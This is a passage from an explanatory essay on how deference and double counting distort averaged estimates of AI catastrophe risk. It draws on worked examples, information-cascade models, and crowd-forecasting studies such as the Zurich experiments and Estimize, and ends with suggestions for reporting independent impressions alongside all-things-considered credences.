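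All three groups give her a reason to come down from 40%. She could stay there only if she believed that each of them is too optimistic, including the one whose members have devoted their careers to the problem. But she would have to trust the superforecasters almost completely to go as low as 1%, and their skill is least certain on this kind of question. Her 10% is well within that range, as are 5% and 20%.

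### Deferring to one person

Many people defer to individuals instead, and Yudkowsky was one of the names that came up most often in Sam Clarke's 2022 survey about AI timelines. In June of that year, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued against giving Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel thinks it is reasonable to defer to people you respect, especially if you don't yet know much about AI. But he thought Yudkowsky's record of predictions about dangerous technology was mixed at best, and that Yudkowsky tended to hold dramatic views too confidently. His examples included Yudkowsky's early predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that Yudkowsky's own team could build AGI before 2010.

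Garfinkel would respond to Yudkowsky's overconfidence by giving more weight to cautious, better-calibrated researchers. In one reply, a reader agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but preferred to correct his numbers and then take them seriously, since he had produced so many of the ideas in the field. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose an adviser says 99%, and his record suggests that his log-odds are usually twice as large as they should be. The corrected figure is 91%, so anyone who then gives him much weight will still end up with a very high number. The correction also assumes that he is right about the direction and wrong only about the strength, and a failed prediction of extinction doesn't support that assumption.

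Another participant separated Yudkowsky's originality from the reliability of his probabilities. On this view, people should defer to original thinkers mainly about which arguments deserve attention, and look elsewhere for numbers. That fits the evidence better, since Yudkowsky's acknowledged success on AI was in seeing the problem early. After the discussion of his essay *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. Evidence that someone has made bad predictions is a reason to trust them less, but Marta can't judge how much less without comparing them with the other people she might trust, whose old predictions may have attracted less scrutiny.

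### How far people do move

If everyone in the tournament had accepted Lewis's argument and regarded the others as equally reliable, they would all have finished with roughly the same estimate. Instead, after months of discussion, the experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. In the institute's later study, the source of Robins's 0.12%, neither the concerned group nor the sceptics moved far towards the other.

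These people may have had good reasons not to change their views. A participant who thinks that the other side misunderstands AI, or has no feel for probability, won't treat its opinion as equal to their own. But people also stick to their own answers when far less is at stake. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people revising an estimate gave some weight to another person's estimate, but less than to their own. One likely reason is that they knew why they had chosen their own answer but saw only the adviser's conclusion. Marta is in the same position when an expert tells her 5% without explaining why.

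Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of their advisers quickly, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Readers who have heard about the Olympiad forecast may therefore trust superforecasters less than their whole record warrants.

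## What goes wrong when deferential numbers are averaged?

People who hear someone else's estimate usually move less than halfway towards it. But if many of them move towards the same person's estimate, that person's judgement is counted several times in the group's average, which can end up far from what the members would estimate on their own.

Lewis, who recommends a great deal of deference, gives a small example in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Adam and Beatrice are still arguing about the oak tree when Charlie, an equally good judge, joins them. Adam's impression is 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each think 40%, so the average of their impressions is 53%. But Beatrice has already moved halfway to Adam and says 60%, which Charlie takes for her own impression. He averages it with Adam's 80% and his own 40%:

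(80% + 60% + 40%) / 3 = 60%

Half of Beatrice's answer comes from Adam, so Charlie has given Adam one and a half times the weight he meant to give him, and Beatrice only half the weight he meant to give her. If a journalist then polls all three, she hears 80%, 60% and 60%, which average 67%. Adam's impression has two thirds of the weight in that average, although nobody thinks he is a better judge than the others.

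### Nine people who defer to a tenth

The distortion can be worse in a larger group. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. One of them, Nadia, reports her own impression. Each of the other nine gives half the weight to their own impression and half to Nadia's. The mean of the ten reports includes her impression once at full strength and nine times at half strength, so its weight is

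(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.55

Nadia's judgement makes up 55% of the average instead of 10%, and each of the others' makes up only 5%. If her impression is 50% and everyone else's is 5%, the ten impressions average 9.5%. But the other nine each report 27.5%, so the average of the reports is about 30%.

To work out how much information the ten reports contain, we assume that each person's impression equals the right answer plus a random error. The right answer is the probability that a perfect reasoner would give on all the available evidence. We also assume that the errors average zero, have the same variance (average squared size) for everyone, and are unrelated to one another. The variance of a weighted average of the impressions is then one person's variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights.

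If k people have equal weights, that sum is k × (1/k)², or 1/k. So any weighted average is as accurate as an equal average of k independent people, where k is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. With Nadia's group, this gives

0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325

1 / 0.325 ≈ 3.1

The ten reports are worth about three independent ones, and enlarging the group hardly helps. If 99 people in a group of a hundred deferred halfway to Nadia, the hundred reports would be worth 3.9 independent ones. No group of this kind can be worth more than four, because about half of Nadia's error always remains in the average. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on correcting group forecasts, makes the general point that the bias from information forecasters share doesn't diminish as the crowd grows.

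The next table shows what happens if each person's impression typically misses the right answer by ten percentage points.

| | Nobody defers | Nine defer halfway to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of each of the nine answers | 10 points | 7.1 points |
| Typical error of the average | 3.2 points | 5.7 points |
| Typical error that the spread of answers suggests | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |

Each of the nine gives a better answer by deferring, because the answer then draws on two people's judgement instead of one. But the average gets worse because all nine drew on the same person. The problem is hard for people who defer to notice, since each has good reason to think their own estimate has improved.

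### Agreement that means less than it seems to

The last row of the table shows a different harm from a shift in the average. Deference halves every difference between the ten answers, which makes the average look more precise even though it has become less accurate. A statistician who assumed the answers were independent would normally estimate the average's error from their spread, and would get 1.6 points when the typical error is 5.7.

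This can happen even if the average doesn't move. If Nadia's impression equals the average of the others', their deference leaves the average unchanged and only makes the group look more united. In the earlier example of the 2026 summit survey, if respondents had moved halfway to a shared opinion of 25%, the median would have stayed the same and the range around it would have narrowed.

People can also become too confident by counting how many others share an opinion. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspects that everyone treats everyone else's dates for advanced AI as independent impressions, when all of them may come from the same ten or so people. He worries that people will then be too slow to change their views, because they think they have more evidence than they do. They may even come to regard the question as more or less settled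 because they keep hearing the same answer. He thinks more openness about deference would also help discussions of p(doom).

Evan Gaensbauer, one of Clarke's readers, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others, and the claim went back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer had forgotten what the ability was, but recalled that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. If Gaensbauer's memory of these conversations is accurate, the dozen people were right to trust Hassabis, but anyone who had already heard Hassabis's opinion should have learnt almost nothing more from theirs.

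### Which way the average moves

Double counting can make a group's p(doom) too high or too low, depending on whose impression is counted repeatedly. When Nadia was the pessimist, deference to her tripled the group's estimate. Suppose instead that her impression is 5% and the other nine people's is 50%. Without deference the average would be 45.5%, but if the nine defer halfway to her, it falls to about 25%.

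Deference can push an average up or down, depending on whom people defer to. A group whose members defer to Yudkowsky will probably report a higher average than their own reasoning supports, and a group whose members defer to superforecasters will probably report a lower one. If a journalist knows that her respondents have deferred but not to whom, she can't tell whether to adjust their average up or down. Lewis thought it almost impossible to detect double counting from a pattern of all-things-considered answers alone.

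### Counting evidence twice

Averaging is only one way to combine opinions. When people have separate evidence, pooling it can sometimes justify a more extreme probability than any of them holds alone, as in Finney's example of the two coins.

*Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, explains this with a coin. Jane and James both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the coin is biased, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Jane flips it five times and gets five heads. Each head is 1.5 times as likely from the biased coin as from a fair one, so her likelihood ratio is 1.5 multiplied by itself five times, or 7.59. James also flips it five times, but gets four heads and a tail, for a ratio of 2.53. Jane ends up at 65% and James at 39%. With both sets of flips, the odds are

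1/4 × 7.59 × 2.53 = 4.8

This is a probability of 83%, well above what either of them believed.

Someone who multiplied Jane's final odds by James's would count the initial presumption of fairness twice, because each answer already includes the starting odds of 1 to 4. The result would be odds of 1.2, or 55%. Multiplying their ratios would also be a mistake if Jane and James had both watched the same five heads. Each would correctly report a ratio of 7.59, but multiplying the two would give 94%, when the five heads justify only 65%. According to the post, people who combine ratios that aren't independent can pull one another to unjustifiably extreme beliefs.

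A little algebra in log-odds, where multiplying becomes adding, covers both mistakes. Let b be the log-odds that both people started from, s the change due to evidence they both have, and j and k the changes due to evidence that only one of them has. Their final log-odds, and three ways of combining them, are:

- Jane's answer: b + s + j
- James's answer: b + s + k
- The correct combination: b + s + j + k
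- The sum of their answers: 2b + 2s + j + k
- The average of their answers: b + s + (j + k)/2

Adding two people's answers counts the information they share twice. Averaging gives the shared information its proper weight but halves the weight of evidence that only one person has. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about weighted averages in general, and points out that nobody can separate shared from private information by looking at the forecasts, since any weight on a forecast applies to both.

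The best way to combine two numbers therefore depends on where they came from. Suppose Marta and Omar both used to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and now say 25%. Their odds have gone from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, a likelihood ratio of 3. If they were both persuaded by the same essay and know nothing else, their combined evidence supports 25%. If each learnt of a different danger, it supports

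1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1

or 50%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this effect synergy and defend it as a desirable feature of a rule for learning from other people's credences. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, likewise argue that whether to average opinions (on a logarithmic scale) or multiply them depends on whether people's information is shared or private.

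Deference can lead a listener to count the same evidence twice. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, Omar learns something that raises his credence to 25%, and Marta says 25% only because he does. A listener who assumes that they each made a separate discovery will conclude 50%, although the only evidence supports 25%. The same mistake makes good news look better than it is. If Omar instead found a reason for optimism with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, he would say 3.6%, and if Marta copied him, the listener would conclude 1.2%.

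This is a stronger form of double counting than the one in Nadia's group. An average of ten answers always lies between the lowest and the highest, but someone who multiplies likelihood ratios can reach near-certainty from a single piece of evidence if enough people repeat it. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Updating on the evidence of others* discusses a multiplying rule called upco, which can in effect add another person's evidence to your own. This helps if the evidence is new to you, but if you have already used it, you count it twice.

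### When people answer one after another

In Nadia's group, nine people deferred once to the same person. In other groups, people often answer in turn and can see the earlier answers. The LessWrong essayist who asked others to count their p(doom) as 100% illustrates this with a jar of beans. Someone writes down a guess of 1,000. An expert at counting beans is about to write 5,000, but sees the first guess, decides that he is probably too high, and writes 3,000. This may well be his best estimate, but the two written guesses average 2,000, while the two people's independent guesses average 3,000.

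The first guess's influence on the average fades only slowly as more people take part. Suppose the first person writes 1,000, and everyone after that privately thinks 5,000 but writes the midpoint between 5,000 and the average of the guesses already on the sheet. After ten people, the average is about 3,600, and the first guess has 35% of the weight. If nobody had looked at the sheet, the average would have been 4,600. After a hundred people, the first guess still has 11% of the weight, compared with 1% if nobody had looked.

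These guessers all change the average a little, but in an information cascade people stop contributing altogether. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which it is best for people to act the same way whatever their own evidence suggests. In its simplest model, a long line of people choose in turn between two options, starting with Ann, Bob and Carol.

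To apply the model to AI, suppose people are deciding in turn whether to sign a statement that AI is dangerous. Danger and safety start out equally likely, and each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each person can see who signed before them, but not why.

Ann signs if her evidence points to danger. Bob can infer her evidence from what she did. If his evidence agrees with hers, he does the same. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that both have signed. Carol knows that Ann's evidence pointed to danger and that Bob's probably did too. Together these outweigh her own evidence, so she signs even if hers points to safety. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from Carol's signature and is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after that. A thousand signatures may rest on the evidence of Ann and Bob, or of Ann alone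 if Bob tossed a coin.

In this example, a cascade has about a 75% chance of being correct, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula. That is only slightly better than the 70% each person would achieve alone, whereas a large group would almost certainly be right if its members could see one another's evidence. Cascades also start quickly. When everyone's evidence is very weak, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people have chosen is about one in a thousand. If Ann's evidence is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, say 71% instead of 70%, Bob should always copy her, and the whole group is then right only 71% of the time, down from about 75%.

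Carol allows for the chance that Bob only followed Ann, so she isn't double counting. The harm is that her own evidence never reaches anybody else. A journalist who knew how far everyone in Nadia's group had deferred could work out their impressions from their reports, but she couldn't recover Carol's evidence from Carol's signature. People in a cascade who understand how it began won't be very confident in it, though, because they know it rests on little evidence. One new piece of public evidence as strong as Ann's could break it.

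Exact probabilities make such a cascade much less likely. If Carol could state a number, she would give a slightly lower one when her own evidence pointed to safety, and later people could learn from the difference. This is a reason to ask for a p(doom) rather than a yes or no. But adding only a few options to yes and no doesn't always help. Suppose people can say only 0%, 50% or 100%, and choose whichever is closest to what they believe. Ann believes 70% or 30%, depending on her evidence, and says 50% either way, so nobody learns anything from her. If the only options were 0% and 100%, her answer would reveal her evidence. Someone who always rounds their p(doom) to 10%, 50% or 90% can hide what they know in the same way.

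Reporting exact numbers doesn't help people who ignore deference. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which everyone assumes that each earlier answer reflects only that person's own evidence. If people start from even odds and report log-odds in turn, with Ann first, Bob correctly adds Ann's evidence to his own. Carol then adds Ann's answer, Bob's answer and her own evidence, so she counts Ann's evidence twice. The count doubles with each later person, reaching 256 for the tenth. If everyone's evidence is equally strong, Ann's evidence affects the tenth person's answer as much as the other nine people's evidence combined. Later people become more and more certain, and if the early evidence was misleading, they become certain of something false.

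The model is meant to show an extreme, and nobody discussing AI risk multiplies evidence this mechanically. But it differs from a cascade in a way that matters for p(doom), because people who have counted the same evidence many times will resist better evidence that should easily change the minds of people in a cascade.

### Answering a published average

A survey or a forecasting website can create a feedback loop. Suppose that a survey publishes the average p(doom) every year, and each respondent gives equal weight to their own impression and last year's average. If nobody's impression changes, the published figure settles at the average of their impressions. But it responds slowly to new evidence. Suppose that the figure has been steady at 10% when a serious incident raises everyone's impression to 30%. The survey will report 20% that year, then 25%, then 27.5%. A reader might mistake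 the effect of one incident for three years of worsening news.

The problem is worse if people lose track of what they thought for themselves. Suppose a group's answers range from 5% to 50%, and in each round everyone moves halfway from their previous answer to the average. After three rounds, the range has shrunk from 45 percentage points to less than six. The average hasn't moved and nobody has learnt anything about AI, but the group now seems to have reached a consensus. A commenter on *Ingroup deference*, an EA Forum post about how far members of a community should trust one another, warned of "deference cycles", where people defer to one another in a loop. Everyone in this example is in such a cycle, because each person's answer comes back to them as part of the average.

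### Impressions that overlap anyway

Even people who don't defer make related errors, because they have read many of the same arguments. Deference therefore adds less error to the average than the calculation for Nadia's group suggests, since there is less separate judgement to lose. Suppose that half of the variance in everyone's errors comes from a shared source. Ten independent impressions are then only as informative as 1.8 unrelated ones, and deferring halfway to Nadia reduces this to 1.5. The typical error of the average rises by about 10%, compared with 80% when the errors were unrelated. The average can still shift as much as before, since Nadia's impression has 55% of the weight in either case.

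People can share information without copying each other's conclusions. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* mentions a demonstration in which people guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar. Their average guess was 871, and the true number was 850. They had all looked at the same jar, so they shared nearly all their information, but averaging worked because they misjudged it in different ways. Ten people who each think through the same essay on AI risk are in a similar position, since any of them might notice a flaw that the others miss. If nine of them adopt the tenth person's verdict instead, the average reflects only one person's check of the argument.

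The comparison with the jar is a little generous to AI forecasters, because everyone could see the whole jar, whereas an essay may leave out half the evidence and mislead all its readers in the same direction, even if they assess it separately. People in a community may also have joined it because they already shared an outlook. *Ingroup deference* suggests asking how a group came to its unusual opinion. If its members began with ordinary views and changed them after doing research, their agreement is evidence. If they held the opinion from the start, their agreement is much weaker evidence to an outsider. One reader replied that effective altruists had always been open to ideas that sound like science fiction, and that this had served them well on AI. The author answered that outsiders can see that record too, so it doesn't explain why members should give it more weight than outsiders do.

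### Deferring to better judges

If Nadia knows far more than the others, giving her a larger share of the average could make it more accurate. Under the same assumptions as before, except that Nadia's errors are smaller than everyone else's, deferring halfway to her improves the average if her typical error is less than about 48% of theirs. Her 55% share is ideal if her typical error is about 30% of theirs. These are demanding standards for one person, but a group could meet them. The average of five people as good as the other nine would just meet the 48% threshold, if their errors were unrelated and Nadia had reported that average instead of her own impression.

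The literature on group forecasts also gives no reason to insist on equal weights. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) calls a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements has a smaller expected squared error than the judgement of a member picked at random. The pick can favour some members, such as the better judges. A simple average can then do worse than the person picked, but there is always some set of weights that does better.

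Adjusting an average can sometimes help even if it gives shared information too much weight. Averaging Jane's and James's log-odds leaves the evidence that only one of them has at half strength. Moving the average a third further from their starting point partly corrects this, but also counts their shared evidence one and a third times. If all three pieces of evidence are independent and typically equally strong, this reduces the expected squared error by a third. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives a more elaborate example in which the gain from private information also outweighs the loss from overweighting shared information.

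So an average with unequal weights, or even some double counting, can be better than a simple one. But these gains depend on someone choosing the weights with the whole group in mind, and people who defer separately don't do that. If the nine regard Nadia as no better and no worse than themselves, then under Lewis's rule each of them should give her number half the weight, just as Beatrice should with Adam's. If all nine apply the rule correctly, Nadia's number gets 55% of the weight in the average, which is more than any of them would have thought it deserved.

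## Do groups judge worse when members see each other's answers?

In the calculation for Nadia's group, deference improved each person's answer but made the average worse. That result depends on assumptions about how people's errors are related, which may not hold in real groups. Several researchers have run experiments in which some people see each other's answers and others work alone. Seeing answers made groups judge worse in some experiments and better in others.

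An early experiment showed that people will ignore their own evidence when others have already answered. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) drew balls from one of two urns without telling participants which. Each participant saw one draw in private, announced a guess in turn, and earned money for naming the right urn. If the first two people named the same urn, the third was in Carol's position when she signed the statement on AI whatever her own evidence suggested. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where it was rational to follow the early guesses.

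Participants could name only one urn or the other, and cascades are much less likely when people give exact numbers. The sequences were also short, so they provide little evidence about how long a mistaken cascade would last.

### Guessing Swiss statistics

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six numerical questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of assaults it registered in 2006. The students took part in groups of twelve in a computer laboratory. They answered each question five times and could earn up to 1.40 Swiss francs per answer. Between attempts, they saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the group's average on two, and all twelve answers on the remaining two. They learnt the true figure only after their fifth attempt.

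In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, students' answers moved closer together when they saw other people's answers, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this by counting the answers above and below the truth and taking the smaller count, which can be at most six in a group of twelve. The smaller count was about one lower when students had seen other answers. Their confidence in their estimates still rose more than it did when they worked alone.

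The finding that groups didn't improve is less firm than the title suggests. In a footnote, Lorenz and colleagues concede that the group's error fell slightly, especially when people saw the average, and that some of their tests support this. They attribute the drop to the questions, on which most guesses were too low but a few enormous ones pulled the average far too high. A student who moved towards the average therefore usually moved towards the truth. For the number of assaults, the first guesses averaged 135,051, while the true figure was 9,272. The researchers judged each group by its geometric mean, which is calculated from the average logarithm of the guesses and is much less sensitive to huge ones. The geometric mean for assaults was 6,039.

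*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) called the result surprising because Rowe, Wright and McColl had reported in 2005 that people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from others.

### Who can see whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, argued that the effect of learning about other members' answers depends on how the group is connected. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a food, then revised their guesses, and could earn up to $10 for an accurate final answer. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In decentralised networks of 40 people, everyone had the same number of contacts and received information about those contacts' guesses. In centralised networks, also of 40, some people had far more influence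 than others. A control group revised its guesses without any information about other people's.

The decentralised groups became more accurate. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn study wisdom of crowds can prevail*, the control groups didn't improve and if anything got slightly worse, so the gain didn't come merely from having more time to think. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that influence made estimates less accurate in the centralised networks.

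The network of who sees whose answers can matter. In an invented example, a jar holds 100 gumballs, and four people guess 90, 110, 160 and 200, which average 140.

| How people revise | New guesses | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 115, 125, 150, 170 | 140 |
| The two best guessers move a tenth of the way to the average, the others halfway | 95, 113, 150, 170 | 132 |
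| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 200 | 145, 155, 180, 200 | 170 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 110 | 100, 110, 135, 155 | 125 |

When everyone has the same influence and is equally willing to revise their guess, the guesses converge but their average stays the same. With equal influence, the average improves only if people with better first guesses revise them less, perhaps because they counted more carefully and know it. In a centralised network, the average moves towards the guess of whoever is in the centre. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, says that the accuracy of such a group depends only on the accuracy of its central members, so a group with a good judge in the centre can also improve.

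This doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because the Zurich groups were also decentralised. Every student saw the same average or the same twelve answers. But those groups improved slightly, and with only 24 groups of twelve in each condition, Lorenz and colleagues might have missed a modest gain.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They concluded that the effect of influence depends on the combination of centralisation and the distribution of first guesses. For example, suppose the right answer is 100 and five people guess 80, 90, 100, 110 and 620. Their average is 200, so if everyone moves towards one member chosen at random, the average improves four times out of five. If the last guess is 120 instead of 620, the average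 is exactly right, and moving towards anyone except the middle guesser makes it worse.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model that could reproduce the Zurich results. It argues that whether influence is good or bad for a group is ill-defined without specifying how accurate and varied the group was initially. Centola's review *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), published in the same year as the reanalysis, still called centralisation the key network property. The two positions are compatible, but Almaatouq and colleagues' result means that nobody can predict the effect of influence from the network alone.

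### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

The study most relevant to averaging people's forecasts comes from finance. On the website Estimize, anyone from professional analysts to students can forecast the earnings per share a company will announce for the quarter. Users post their forecasts one after another, and the site publishes the average, called the consensus. Until November 2015, they could open a page showing the current consensus and everyone's forecasts before posting their own.

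The site recorded which pages each user opened. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used these records to study 38,115 forecasts that 2,516 people made for 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. For the same announcement, people who had opened the page showing others' forecasts were about 0.7 cents a share more accurate than people who hadn't, or about 0.3 cents after adjusting for differences between users. But when each group's forecasts were averaged, the group that hadn't opened the page had the more accurate average 59% of the time.

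By one of Da and Huang's estimates, the consensus would be 3.8 cents further from the truth if all users had looked at each other's forecasts than if none had. That is large compared with the median error of 3 cents, but it is probably an overestimate, because users may look more often when a company is hard to predict. When Da and Huang measured the consensus against the error of Wall Street analysts on the same announcement, the difference was only about 0.8 cents.

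The users had chosen whether to look, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the company in 2015. For randomly selected stocks, they hid the Estimize forecasts from randomly selected users, who could still see the Wall Street consensus. They paired each of these blind forecasts with the forecast made closest in time by a user who could see the full page. This left 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

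The blind forecasts were individually less accurate by about 0.2 cents, but their average was more accurate than the average of the other forecasts for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that if hiding the forecasts made no difference, the blind average would do this well less than once in ten thousand times. A simple sign test on the same counts gives about 0.02, so the result still favours the blind average but is much weaker evidence than they claim.

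After posting a blind forecast, users could see the full page and revise. In a pilot covering 13 announcements, the average of the blind forecasts was closer than the average of the revised ones ten times and further off twice, with one tie. But the ten wins were small. For Apple, the blind average was off by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. For Gilead Sciences, the blind average was worse by 2.9 cents, which nearly offset all ten wins combined. Across the 13 announcements, the average error was 22.9 cents for both, so the pilot suggests that blind averages are closer more often, but not that they are more accurate overall.

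Convinced by the results, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had posted their own. Among 1,641 stocks it covered both before and after the change, its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's consensus 56.7% of the time before and 64.1% after. Something else may have caused the improvement, since the whole site switched at once, leaving no comparison group. Da and Huang checked one possible cause, growth in the number of forecasts, and still found an improvement among stocks with similar numbers of forecasts. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

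### How people can improve while their average gets worse

Individuals did better on Estimize when they could see other forecasts, and the consensus did worse. Both can happen because of an identity that holds for any set of numerical answers:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the answers and their mean. Suppose a company is about to announce earnings of 50 cents a share, and four people forecast 40, 48, 54 and 62 cents. The next table compares these forecasts with the ones the group would give if the last three people saw the first forecast and moved halfway towards it.

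| | Nobody looks | Three people move halfway to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 40, 48, 54, 62 | 40, 44, 47, 51 |
| Average | 51 | 45.5 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 66 | 36.5 |
| Diversity | 65 | 16.25 |
| Squared error of the average | 1 | 20.25 |

The person who moved from 62 to 51 gains most, because 51 is almost exactly right. But their high forecast had been offsetting the first person's low one. Now most of that offset is gone, and the first person's mistake affects all four answers. Deference reduces both the individuals' errors and the diversity of their answers, so the group's average gets worse whenever diversity falls by more than the errors do.

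Da and Huang found the same pattern. In the pilot, the revised forecasts were individually more accurate than the blind ones for ten of the 13 announcements, but less diverse. In the earlier data, when more of the late forecasters had looked at the page, early and late forecasts were more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

The Zurich experiment fits the same identity. Diversity fell sharply while the group's error fell slightly at most, so the students' individual errors must have fallen, at least on the logarithmic scale Lorenz and colleagues used. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions, and the median individual error dropped from 11.9 points to 10.0 and then 9.8 over three rounds. The participants were right to pay attention to each other, but more accurate individual answers don't show whether the group's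 average improved.

The best approach for the group can therefore differ from the best approach for each member. Estimize users gave their own information too much weight for their individual forecasts to be as accurate as possible. Da and Huang suggest that this overconfidence helped the consensus and may be one reason it beat Wall Street's. The site's scoring somewhat encouraged overconfidence, since a bold forecast earned far more points than a cautious one if right and lost far more if wrong.

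Users also gave their own information less weight when the page included forecasts from influential users, whose work others viewed often. If influential users raised their forecasts while the company's share price was falling, the final consensus tended to become less accurate. This would matter less if influential users were more accurate than the rest, but Da and Huang say in their introduction that they are not and in a later section that they are.

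When people post in turn, early mistakes have more time to spread than in the two laboratory studies, where people answered in simultaneous rounds. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* also reports harm when people answer one after another.

### Whether the results apply to AI catastrophe

Researchers can check Estimize forecasts against the earnings companies announce every quarter, and the Zurich students learnt the right answer within minutes. Nobody can score a p(doom) this way. Even a catastrophe wouldn't show whether 10% had been a reasonable estimate beforehand. So nobody can repeat Da and Huang's comparison for p(doom), and we can't use the size of the effect on Estimize to work out how far an average p(doom) is from the truth, or in which direction.

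The identity above doesn't depend on feedback, so it also holds for p(doom) if we again define the right answer as the probability a perfect reasoner would give. But without knowing the right answer, we can measure only diversity. If a group's estimates move closer together after discussion, its members may have corrected each other's mistakes or copied them.

People could also see each other's numbers, move closer together and become more confident without ever learning the answer, as the Zurich students did over five attempts. Lorenz and colleagues guess that people herd even more when a question has no settled answer. The Persuasion Tournament is some evidence against this for AI risk, since its two groups remained far apart after months of discussion. But its participants argued about reasons as well as numbers, and many started with strong opinions, which few people have about the Zurich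 study's questions, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border.

The advantage of blind forecasts is less certain to carry over to AI risk, because it depends on some people guessing too high and others too low. Estimize users can learn from past results that they are usually too optimistic about a company, and correct for it. People who estimate AI risk get no such results, so they could all err in the same direction for years, and the average of their independent impressions would err in that direction too.

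Seeing each other's answers can still make a group judge worse. In a group that starts out biased, answers cluster more tightly around the wrong value after people learn each other's estimates, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that groups easily go wrong on questions that suggest a compelling but mistaken answer, even when logic alone can settle them. Participants who began by admitting they weren't sure learned more than those who began confident and wrong. Questions about AI risk may also suggest a compelling but mistaken answer, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide which answer is mistaken. Someone who expects a catastrophe may think sceptics are wrongly assuming that the future will resemble the past, while a sceptic may think the other side has been misled by a vivid story.

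The improvement in Becker's decentralised groups depends most on people knowing how good their own judgement is. A person who has just counted gumballs carefully has some reason to resist a careless majority. With AI risk, people may hold firm because they understand the subject better, or because they are stubborn or have publicly defended an estimate. The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study both held firm, although at least one must be far from the right answer, so firmness was a poor sign of accuracy there.

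We also don't know how centralised the influence on p(doom) is. Clarke's survey suggests that a few people have a great deal of influence on AI timelines. If the same is true of p(doom), the average will depend heavily on their judgement, and we can't tell from the gumball experiments or the earnings forecasts whether those people are right.

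## Can double counting be prevented or corrected?

A journalist averaging people's estimates of AI risk can try to avoid counting the judgement of those they defer to several times, even though she can't find out whether that judgement is right. The easiest way is to have everyone say whether their number reflects only their own reasoning or also other people's views. If Marta says "40% by my own reasoning, 10% after allowing for what the experts think", the journalist can average the 40% with the experts' answers, and a friend who wants to know what Marta believes can use the 10%.

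Lewis would usually publish the impression, but Claire Zabel, replying to his essay, preferred that people state both the impression and the all-things-considered credence. She ranked the impression alone second and the credence alone last, and worried that calls for modesty would lead people to publish only the credence. Lewis accepted that risk, but thought most people in the wider world deferred too little for it to do much harm yet.

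Zabel's ranking seems right, because an impression published alone can also mislead. If a newspaper reports only Marta's 40%, readers will assume she believes it. A reader who starts at 5% and moves halfway towards 40% ends up at 22.5%. Moving halfway towards what she actually believes would have given 7.5%. Labelling the number as an impression doesn't help if someone quotes it without the label, as happened to Hinton's "more than 50%". Speakers can make this less likely by giving their impression and their all-things-considered credence in the same sentence.

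Many people have no independent impression to report. Clarke suggests they name the person they are deferring to. In one sample answer, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but hasn't checked the model's assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. A journalist who already has Cotra's forecast could leave out the second speaker's forecast and treat the first speaker's as partly borrowed from Cotra.

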